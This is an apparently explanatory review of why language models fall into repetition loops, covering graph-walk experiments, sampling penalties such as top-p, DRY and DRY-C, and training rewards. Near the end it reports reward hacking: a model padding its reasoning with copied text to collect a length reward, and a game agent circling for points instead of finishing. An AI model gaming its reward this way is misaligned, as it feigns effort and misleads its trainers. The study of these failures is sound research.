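Another OpenThinker3-1.5B trace shows something similar in mathematics. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. Such a number must be even and divisible by 11. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside and required the three remaining digits in even positions to add up to 18, which is possible only if the last digit is 0. The model noted the contradiction, since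 0 isn't among the digits, but it went back to the rule for 11, derived the same sums and made the same mistake about five more times.

The teacher corrected the error at once and reached the right answer in all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times in its new continuations before identifying it. When sampled at temperature 0.7, all 50 of the teacher's continuations escaped the loop, compared with 19 of the student's.

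Those figures don't fit the second cause exactly, because the teacher clearly preferred one step, whereas in a pure case it would choose evenly. Pipis and colleagues think both causes were at work, and reproduced the combination with a ten-path graph. In its training walks, the correct path has a probability of 50%, and four of the nine wrong paths have 12.5% each. If the student can't identify the correct path but can recognise a wrong one it has just tried, the best it can learn is to give that path its usual 12.5% and divide the other 87.5% among the remaining nine. Each of those gets 9.7%, so greedy decoding takes the path that has just failed. On average, the trained model visited its most frequent path almost 17 times per walk.

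The divisibility trace later fell into a second loop. After finding its first mistake, the student adopted another wrong equation, which led it to search for three digits that add up to 17. It found all three possible sets but kept checking them instead of counting them and moving on. When the researchers gave the teacher this text, all five of its greedy continuations also looped, so the student's size can't be the only cause. The teacher may have learning errors of its own, or the long stretch of confused text may have made its next steps more confused.

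### What a higher temperature repairs

A higher temperature helps by making the model less likely to pick the same option every time. The table shows this for the student in the proposition, which is at a hub with five paths it can't tell apart.

| Temperature | Back to the start | Correct path | One of four wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
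| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

By these figures, at a temperature of 0.2 the student would return to the start about nine times before leaving the hub, and at a temperature of 1 it would return less than once on average. The trained model averaged about six returns at 0.2. Raising the temperature reduces the returns, but it never makes the correct path more probable than any of the wrong ones. Even if every option were equally likely, the student would pick the correct path only one time in six.

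The effect of sampling on accuracy then depends on what the model does after a wrong choice. The original training walks never took a wrong path, so the model had no example of recovering from one, and its accuracy stayed near chance at every temperature. Pipis and colleagues also trained a model on walks that sometimes took a wrong path and came back. This model's accuracy rose with temperature because it could keep trying, but its walks remained longer than necessary. In its training walks, the correct path has a probability of 50% at the hub, so choosing it takes two visits on average, whereas a student that gives it a probability of 14% needs about seven.

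Temperature works better against correlated errors. When every path should have a probability of 20% and the favourite has 21%, sampling at a temperature of 1 almost removes the effect of the lead. In that version of the task, the model's walks at high temperature were close in length to the walks it had learned from. The ten-path model, which combines both causes, also improved, from 15% accuracy under greedy decoding to 80% at a temperature of 1.

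The paper therefore calls raising the temperature a stopgap when the learning errors are large and a reasonable fix when they are small. Raising it also helped only partly in real traces. In the letter-pairing problem, an increase from 0.7 to 1 raised the number of student continuations with a key insight from one to eight out of 50, still far below the teacher's 32. Duan and colleagues found that digit loops persisted at a temperature of 1 and warn that more randomness often makes reasoning less accurate.

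### Changing what the student learns

Pipis and colleagues propose reducing the errors themselves by making the teacher's text easier to learn from. A developer could find the points where the student predicts the text worst and add short hints there. They also suggest better-ordered training material and model designs that handle hard steps better. They did not retrain any language models to test these proposals.

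In their graph experiments, one change aimed at correlated errors did work. They altered the random walks so that each path already tried became ten percentage points less likely on later visits to the hub. Under greedy decoding, the model trained on these walks never repeated a path and solved every test graph. A comparable change for reasoning models would be to train on traces that try a new approach after one fails.

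Changing the training objective can also make the hard step learnable. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains models to predict the order of upcoming tokens as well as the next token. On a star graph with five paths of length five, this was the only tested objective that gave perfect accuracy. The experiment used the original puzzle, without jumps back to the start, so it doesn't show whether the new objective would also prevent loops.

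*Jais 3* targeted the loops directly by training its models away from the tokens that had started loops in the models' own output, which cut the average loop rate to 1.2%. This training teaches a model to choose something else at those points, but not necessarily the step that solves the problem.

### How far the graphs explain large models

The graph experiments show that both kinds of learning error can cause loops in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They are weak evidence about large models, though, because the puzzle is an extreme case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a minimal textbook example of a task designed to make next-token training fail. The steps in ordinary reasoning may rarely be so hard to tell apart.

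The evidence that the theory explains looping in real models rests on broad patterns and two traces that the researchers analysed in detail. Models loop more when they are small, distilled or given difficult problems, as the theory predicts, but other explanations would predict much the same. Both traces come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the counts of successful continuations depend on GPT-5's judgement. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why the Phi-4 models tend to loop after they have found the answer. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other factors probably contribute, including errors that build up during a response. They counted loops only in models with up to about 32 billion parameters, so applying their explanation to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

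Researchers disagreed about what causes repetition before reasoning models existed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides the explanations into those that attribute it to repetition in the training text and those that attribute it to the trained network, especially circuits that copy earlier text. It cites a 2023 study that supports the first view, in which Li and colleagues found that models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and that blocking part of the model's attention to repeated words during training reduced repetition.

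Risk aversion combines both explanations. The training text contains the repeatable step, and that step becomes the most probable one because the network fails to learn the alternative. Researchers could test this on language models using the hints that Pipis and colleagues propose. They could train two copies of a student model on the same teacher traces, add hints at the hardest points for only one copy, and compare how often each copy loops.

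## Why loops persist and which sampling rules end them

In the star-graph task, each return to the start made another return slightly less probable, so the model eventually left the loop. In ordinary text, by contrast, each copy of a phrase usually raises the probability of the next, which researchers call self-reinforcement. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) observed this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones.

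In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times. They compared, for example, the probability of the second "oranges" in "I love oranges. I love oranges" with that of the first. A single earlier copy made more than 90% of tokens more probable. The probabilities rose with further copies and then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding tends to write.

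*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 3% to almost 100%. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often researchers inserted the word "purple" into the models' output, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

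People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, and it happens in only about 0.02% of cases in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used for training. They suggest that the model learns the shortcut of finding an earlier passage that matches the current one and copying the token that followed it. This is often useful because names and set phrases recur, but in a loop each copy adds another passage to match.

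### The chance that a loop continues

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, study what happens after a loop has begun. While the loop lasts, the text so far is completely predictable, so the next token of the loop has a definite probability under any sampling rule. Multiplying these probabilities over one copy of the repeated span gives Q, the chance of completing that copy. The chance that the loop lasts for at least m more copies is then:

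survival = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Researchers can calculate this from a single pass of the model over the repeated text, without waiting for loops to occur.

Suppose a repeating span has 10 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.999. Under pure sampling, which draws from the model's probabilities without discarding any tokens, the chance of 100 more copies is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. If self-reinforcement raises the probability to 0.9999, the chance is about 90%. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the loop never ends, because the loop token alone has more than 90% of the probability at every position and the rule discards every alternative.

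Small changes in the chance of staying in a loop have large effects on how often long loops occur. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their weights removed, gives an upper limit on this frequency. The limit is the chance of entering a loop multiplied by the per-step chance of staying in it raised to the power of the number of steps. If 10% of responses enter a loop and the chance of staying is 99% at each of 300 steps, the limit is about 0.5%. Halving the share of responses that enter a loop halves the limit, while lowering the chance of staying to 98% cuts it by a factor of about 21.

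### When a loop locks

Chen and Wang call a position in a loop locked when the sampling rule leaves the loop token as the only option. If q is the model's own probability for that token, the conditions are:

- Under top-p sampling with p above 0.5, the position is locked exactly when q is at least p.
- Under greedy decoding, it is locked exactly when q is higher than the probability of every other token.
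- Under pure sampling, it is never locked, because every token keeps some probability.

If every position is locked in every later copy, only the output limit can end the loop. One open position is enough for an eventual escape, but top-p sampling makes that escape less likely. Suppose a span has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.88 and 0.995, and the strongest rival at the third position has a probability of 0.05. With p = 0.9, the rule locks three positions and keeps two tokens at the third, where it raises the repeating token's probability from 0.88 to 0.88 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.95. If the original probabilities stay the same in each copy, the loop lasts ten more copies 58% of the time under top-p sampling and 18% of the time under pure sampling, while greedy decoding repeats the span until the output limit.

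A low temperature can make locking easier if the software applies it before top-p. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses this order, so at a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position when p is 0.9. By default, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, discards tokens before applying temperature, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

Chen and Wang tested 150 spans, repeated up to 200 times, on each of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The spans were English and Chinese sentences and hand-written lines of code and dialogue. Sampling with p = 0.9 locked 1,568 of the 1,650 span-model pairs (95%) at every position throughout the last ten copies, while pure sampling locked none. With p = 0.9, the share of spans locked ranged from 71% for Google's Gemma-2-2B to 100% for several models.

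These figures describe loops that have already lasted a long time, but a real loop must continue long enough to lock. The average chance that a loop starting from three copies would last to the end of the test was 70% for Qwen3-8B and 0.1% for Gemma-2-9B, although 142 of Gemma's 150 spans were locked by then. The high share of locked spans is therefore a poor guide to how often a model gets stuck in practice.

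A loop can also use up the whole output without locking. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output, such as tables, lists and data records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At its developer's recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 responses. When no tokens were discarded and the temperature stayed at 0.6, it did so in 53. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the count fell from 54 to 40. Also raising the temperature to 1 reduced the count to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama, but Llama then produced only 47% of the items requested, down from 66%.

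Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains how a loop can last so long even though escape is always possible. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to e^(logit ÷ T). The loop therefore becomes harder to leave as the gap widens between the loop token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the narrowest gap within each copy of the repeated text had a median of 0.36 in the second copy, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In most loops it then levelled off, typically at about 4.2.

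If only one token can end the loop, and its logit is 4.2 below that of the token that continues it, the chance of escape is about 1.5% per copy at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the chance is about one in 4,400, so escape would take about 4,400 copies on average, far more than most output limits allow.

Text may stay repetitive even after an exact loop ends. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 began to loop, which cut the share of looping outputs from 68% to 6%, but 94% of outputs were still more repetitive than nearly all human text. Rewinding to the start of the loop and sampling again removed every exact loop, yet 91% of outputs remained repetitive. Farid attributes this to the earlier text, which still favours repetition when these methods change the randomness of the next choice.

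### Why a fixed penalty often fails

A sampling-time repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once a token has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for every appearance. Chen and Wang show that under top-p sampling a position stays locked despite a deduction of d whenever:

ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

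The first term is the log-odds of the loop token. With p = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2.2. A deduction of 1 raises the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to 0.961, a deduction of 2 to 0.985, and a deduction of 3 to 0.9945.

Self-reinforcement can easily carry a loop past these thresholds. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 to 18 across models. A presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of spans locked in ten of the eleven models and 19% in Gemma-2-2B.

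A penalty that keeps growing can guarantee escape, provided that it outgrows this quantity:

ln(q ÷ u)

Here u is the total probability of all tokens that have not yet appeared in the text. The condition uses these tokens because only they are certain to avoid the penalty. Another token that has already appeared may have its logit lowered as much as the loop token's. If u stays above some fixed positive level, any penalty that grows without limit drives the chance of another copy towards zero.

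If q is almost 1 and u is 0.0001, ln(q ÷ u) is about 9.2. With p = 0.9, any deduction greater than 9.2 − 2.2 = 7 breaks the lock. For a token that appears once per copy, a frequency penalty of 0.1 reaches a deduction of 7 after about 70 copies, and a penalty of 0.5 reaches it after about 14.

A frequency penalty works only if the program counts far enough back. When the penalty covered the full text, no spans were still locked at the end of the tests. But llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits how much the penalty can lower a token's score. With that window and a penalty of 0.5, between 56% and 99% of spans stayed locked in the same ten models.

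A growing frequency penalty also penalises common tokens outside loops. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) found in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that it eventually bans these tokens in long reasoning traces. In their example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then began repeating another. Chen and Wang found that a frequency penalty of 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7, but the number of responses with any loop rose from 58 to 85 and the share of requested items fell from 66% to 43%.

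Ginart and colleagues avoid this by penalising a token according to how much space a compression program could save by encoding it as part of a repeated sequence. They report that this let open reasoning models use greedy decoding without loops, whereas standard penalties left loops in up to 4% of outputs.

### A penalty that breaks data formats

Another common penalty scales the logit of any token that has already appeared, instead of subtracting from it. It divides the logit by a setting θ when the logit is positive and multiplies it by θ when the logit is negative. Hugging Face's library, llama.cpp and many other programs offer this penalty, and Ollama, which runs models locally, turns it on by default at θ = 1.1.

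The sign of a logit is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, ran five models twice with θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs should have produced identical text, but 58% to 96% of their tokens differed. A few early changes account for much of this difference, because texts rarely match again once they diverge. Even so, the same θ can penalise repetition weakly in one model and strongly in another.

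The same penalty can damage JSON, a data format that reuses brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. Suppose the correct closing bracket has a logit of 20 and a wrong token that has not yet appeared has a logit of 17. With θ = 1.3, the bracket's logit drops to 15.4 and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. With θ = 1.1, it drops only to 18.2 and greedy decoding still picks the bracket. Hollows tested a seven-billion-parameter coding model on generating JSON in 200 real-world formats. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3.

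### How DRY works and which loops it misses

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already occurred. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in 2024, and llama.cpp and other programs for running open models have since adopted it. With its default settings, the deduction from a token's logit is:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(match − 2), if match is at least 2

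The match is the number of tokens at the end of the text that also appear earlier, in the same order, directly before the candidate token. Suppose each word is one token, and a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" now ends with "the cat sat on the". The match for "mat" is five, which lowers its score by 4.3, while the score of "sofa" is unchanged. A match of ten lowers a token's score by about 70, which is enough to end almost any loop.

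Chat transcripts, tables and lists repeat line breaks and labels by design, so DRY exempts certain tokens, called sequence breakers. By default these are tokens containing a line break, a colon, a quotation mark or an asterisk. DRY never penalises a breaker, and a match can't extend across one. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested the exemption on prompts that ask for tables and dialogue. DRY penalised a token that the format needed at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

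The exemption also limits the penalty on loops that contain many breakers. If the longest stretch between breakers has g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the loop has repeated. For stretches of at least three tokens, the penalty is therefore at most 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3). A JSON record such as "city": "Paris" has a breaker every few tokens, so DRY may hardly penalise a loop that repeats it.

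Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences and repeating those sentences. The table shows how many of the spans that lock under top-p sampling alone stayed locked under DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Largest possible penalty | Spans still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 249 of 407 |
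| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |
| 12 | 123 | 0 of 412 |

DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans when the inserted punctuation was semicolons, which are not breakers. The colons therefore made the difference because they are breakers, not because they added punctuation.

Loops in freely written text fit the same pattern. Across six models, none of the 199 loops that occurred with DRY turned on had a stretch of more than seven tokens between breakers. In the four runs that Chen and Wang examined most closely, DRY removed all 123 loops with longer stretches or no breakers. But the number of loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, apparently because some responses that DRY steered out of one loop fell into another.

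This gap matters because loops are most common in structured output. At the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured responses and no prose responses. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured responses and 7% of prose responses.

### Counting copies instead of matching length

Removing the breakers eliminates these loops but damages the format. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the share of valid JSON from 31% under ordinary DRY to 18%. Chen and Wang instead add a second penalty based on the number of copies:

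penalty = 0.8 × 3^(count − 2), if count is at least 2

The count is the number of times the last 24 tokens have already occurred followed by the same candidate token. Breakers don't interrupt this comparison, and the penalty applies to them too. The penalty is 0.8 at a count of two, 7.2 at four and 65 at six. The combined method, DRY-C, uses the larger of the two penalties.

The program looks back 4,096 tokens, which limits how large even this penalty can grow. For the most persistent loop measured, the maximum penalty would still be large enough to stop spans of up to 678 tokens from repeating forever.

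They then compared four settings on 1,800 structured responses from five models.

| Sampling rule | Responses with a loop | Responses looping to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loops that remained under DRY-C typically ended after five or six copies. The models produced about as many of the requested items with DRY-C as with DRY. With the count penalty alone, all five models produced more of the items than with the recommended settings, but four of them produced 4 to 7 percentage points fewer than with DRY.

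### DRY's cost in mathematics

A mathematical derivation has to repeat expressions exactly, and DRY penalises a repeat from its third token onwards. The table gives accuracy at the recommended settings and the change in percentage points under each penalty.

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | With DRY-C | Count penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
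| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −10.8 | −1.0 |

DRY is meant to prevent runaway output, but it sometimes caused it. Of the 85 MATH500 problems that Qwen3-4B no longer solved under DRY, 58 ended at the token limit. In another case, the model derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

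Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. Llama-3-70B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with DRY and 92.1% without it, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by only 0.1 points. Weidmann and colleagues had DRY look back 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096, so Chen and Wang considered whether this could explain the disagreement. With the shorter distance, Qwen3-4B recovered five points on MATH500 but still scored 9.2 points lower than without DRY, and Llama-3.1-8B's score barely changed.

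The larger model and the easier test are the most likely remaining explanations. Weidmann and colleagues did not report results on mathematics harder than GSM8K. Their result doesn't show that DRY is safe for small reasoning models, and Chen and Wang's results don't show that it would harm a 70-billion-parameter model.

The two evaluations also measured different kinds of repetition. In Weidmann and colleagues' main tests, on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 12.4% of generated tokens extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens. DRY reduced this to 6.5%. Penalising random tokens equally often had almost no effect, which is good evidence that DRY's sequence matching caused the improvement. In a separate comparison of 600 pairs of responses, human raters judged DRY better at avoiding loops 48% of the time and worse 7%.

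However, those main tests used pure sampling at a temperature of 1 and stopped after 256 tokens. No loop can lock under pure sampling, and few can grow very long in 256 tokens. The tests therefore show that DRY reduces short-range repetition, but they were unlikely to reveal the long structured loops that Chen and Wang found. Each team was evaluating its own method, but both agree that removing the breakers damages formatting.

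### Repetition that users want and repetition in new words

Penalties on exact repetition also interfere when a user asks for repetition. Chen and Wang gave two models tasks such as copying a sentence five times or adding the same line to every item in a list. At the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B in 120. DRY cut these successes to 29 and 17, and the count penalty alone cut them to 76 and 62. A developer could turn the penalty off for such requests, but would first have to recognise them.

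On this evidence, the count penalty alone works better for reasoning and copying, while DRY-C suits long lists in which every item should be new. Both penalties compare exact tokens, so a model can continue a loop by changing a few words. When DRY-C replaced DRY on Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that had no exact loop but mostly near-identical lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, though the total share of repetitive responses fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

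In reasoning traces, this kind of repetition can use up the whole token budget. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B on 18 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.2, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. None of the traces looped word for word, but in 13 of them the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached the limit.

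## When the training reward causes loops

Loops can start without any fault in the reward, as in the star-graph experiments. But a reward can also cause repetition directly, by giving more reward for repetition than for finishing the task. Researchers saw this problem in games and robotics long before they used RL on language models.

### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose an agent can either finish a course for a bonus of 5 or keep circling past a target that gives 1 point every 10 steps. RL often discounts later rewards, so that a reward counts for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a point that arrives after 10 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Circling for ever is worth:

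0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ ÷ (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

Circling is worth almost twice the bonus for finishing, so an agent that maximises its reward never finishes, even if the finish line is one step away. With a discount factor of 0.98, circling is worth only about 4.5, which is less than the agent would get by finishing.

In 2016, OpenAI described a case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

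Designers add intermediate rewards because an agent that earns something only at the finish may never get there by chance. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add them without making a cycle profitable. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a potential, such as a measure of progress, and rewards changes in it:

extra reward = discount × potential of new state − potential of old state

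Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 2 and 3. Without discounting, moving to the second state gives an extra reward of 1 and moving back gives −1, so a round trip adds nothing. With a discount of 0.99, the two moves give 0.97 and −1.02, so a round trip makes a small loss. Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential drops to zero when the run ends, the extra reward has the same total whether the agent finishes or circles for ever, so which is better depends only on the original reward.

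A reward for longer answers can't take this form. Rewarding a model for every token is like giving the text a potential that rises with its length, but the rewards cancel only if the model loses the whole amount at the end, which would remove the incentive to write more. Repeating a sentence also doesn't return a language model to an earlier state, because the text is longer each time. The model can therefore collect a length reward for every copy.

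### Length rewards that produced repetition

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted a model to think for longer about questions it was likely to get wrong. They started with Llama-3.1-8B and trained it to imitate long reasoning traces from a larger model. When they then used RL with a reward for correct answers only, the traces grew until many ran into the output limit, and accuracy fell. They replaced this reward with one that also depends on length:

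reward = end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos(π × length ÷ limit))

Here "start" is the reward for an answer of almost no length, and "end" is the reward for one just under the limit of 14,336 tokens. As answers get longer, the reward for correct ones falls from 2 to 1, which favours brevity, and the reward for wrong ones rises from −10 to 0, which favours length. An answer that reaches the limit gets −10.

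| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (the limit) | −10 | −10 |

Lengthening an answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens lowers the reward by 0.7 if the answer is correct and raises it by 7.1 if it is wrong. If the extra text doesn't affect accuracy, the longer answer gets a higher reward on average whenever the model gets the question right fewer than 10 times in 11. On those questions, copying earlier text is rewarded as much as fruitless thinking, provided that the model stops before the limit.

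With enough training, the model did start repeating itself to lengthen its traces on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that it increased when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic. Still, length and accuracy were steadier than under the reward for correctness alone, and test results improved.

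The repetition in this case was a way of filling space, not a loop that runs to the output limit, which would have earned the lowest possible score. That penalty matters a great deal. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler reward from earlier work, which adds length ÷ limit to the reward for correctness. By step 54 of training, 52.9% of answers were reaching the limit, and accuracy had dropped severely.

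The researchers' own length reward rises to a peak as answers get longer, then falls to −1 at the length limit. Training went well with the peak at 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the limit. With the peak at the limit, the reward no longer discouraged very long answers, so lengths soon approached the limit again and the program had to cut answers off.

This reward depended only on the answer's length and whether its format was valid, not on whether it was correct. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it still averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% for a copy trained on correctness. Repetition was high at first, mainly because the model wrote its final answer several times, but it fell within 15 steps and stayed low. Xin and colleagues also show an answer with a repeated phrase and suggest that such models may be exploiting the length reward. They don't report how many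 of the cut-off answers under the simpler reward were repetitive, so the 52.9% figure is evidence of runaway length, not of loops.

### Penalising repetition during training

A developer can discourage repetition by adding a penalty for it to the training reward. Unlike the sampling-time penalties, this changes the model's weights. Yeo and colleagues used a program that moves a 40-token window along each answer. If the text in the window has already appeared, every token in it gets a reward of −0.05.

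This penalty outweighs the incentive to pad. Where the reward for wrong answers rises fastest with length, one more token adds about 0.0011, and the penalty for a copied token is about 45 times that. But the penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model can avoid it by changing at least one token in every 40.

Of two models trained with the length-based reward, the one that also had the repetition penalty wrote shorter traces and did better on tests. Yeo and colleagues also examined how far back each reward should count. Their RL method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can credit a token with later rewards at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, so most of the penalty falls on tokens near the repetition. They gave the penalty and the length-based reward separate discount factors.

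| Discount on length-based reward | Discount on repetition penalty | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | Before RL | 50.4% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% |

Concentrating the penalty near the repeated text helped a little on MATH500 but not on the AIME. Discounting the reward for the answer hurt performance because it gave early steps too little credit for a correct result. The model learned to drop one approach after another before any of them could work. With a discount factor of 0.99, it scored lower than before RL.

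A much stricter repetition penalty reduced accuracy in an experiment in *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2025). The method records the shortest correct answer the model has given to each question and rewards correct answers that are shorter. One version also subtracted from the reward the share of an answer's tokens that belong to repeated three-token sequences. The table shows average tokens and accuracy for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

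| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | 661; 79.1% | 2,978; 81.1% | 8,171; 26.6% |
| HAPO with repetition penalty | 404; 73.6% | 2,782; 73.1% | 6,996; 17.7% |

The penalty lowered scores by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. Three tokens may be just "x + 1", and a derivation has to repeat such expressions many times, which is also why DRY did badly on mathematics. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong and suggest using longer sequences and a smaller weight.

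The reward formula supports this suspicion. HAPO normally gives every correct answer at least 0.3 and every wrong answer at most 0. If half the tokens in a long correct answer belong to repeated sequences, the repetition penalty can lower its reward from 0.3 to −0.2. A short wrong answer with 10% of its tokens in repeated sequences can get −0.1, so training may favour the wrong answer. Longer answers also tend to contain more repeated sequences, so the penalty probably acted as a second reward for brevity.

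### How GRPO weakens the penalty on long wrong answers

A reward that ignores length can still favour long wrong answers, a bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, traces to GRPO's averaging over the tokens in each answer. Each token's weight in the update is:

weight = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.002 when the answer has 500 tokens and −0.0002 when it has 5,000. A model that adds 4,500 tokens of repeated checking to a 500-token mistake cuts the penalty on each token to a tenth. Correct answers have a positive advantage, so shorter ones get more reinforcement per token.

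Dividing by answer length never gives repetition in a wrong answer a positive weight, but it discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, so the wrong answers that remain may become longer. Dr. GRPO removes this effect by dividing by a constant instead, such as the output limit. It also omits the division by the group's standard deviation.

The researchers compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. At first, answers grew longer under both methods. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the tests.

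They also found the same division in the PPO code of five open-source projects, although the published PPO formula doesn't include it. One of the five is OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the growth they saw when they rewarded only correctness.

Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, which supports the explanation. *R²PO* (2026) reports only a small change early in training. On 100 GSM8K questions, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after 100 steps, while correct answers stayed at 212.

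*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method, where correct answers dominate the updates and outputs become shorter. When Nohara and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, but this could be because hard questions make answers both longer and less accurate. All these figures measure length, so they don't show how much of the extra text was repetition.

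### Answer thrashing

A mistake in the reward can also cause a loop that isn't itself rewarded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers during training. In the example, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but keeps writing 48. It comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident", blames a demon, derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

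The correct answer is 24, but a wrong answer key in training had given the model a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with this kind of error, which suggests that training taught the model an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. Each time the model tries to state the result, it gives the learned answer, then checks its working, finds the conflict and starts again.

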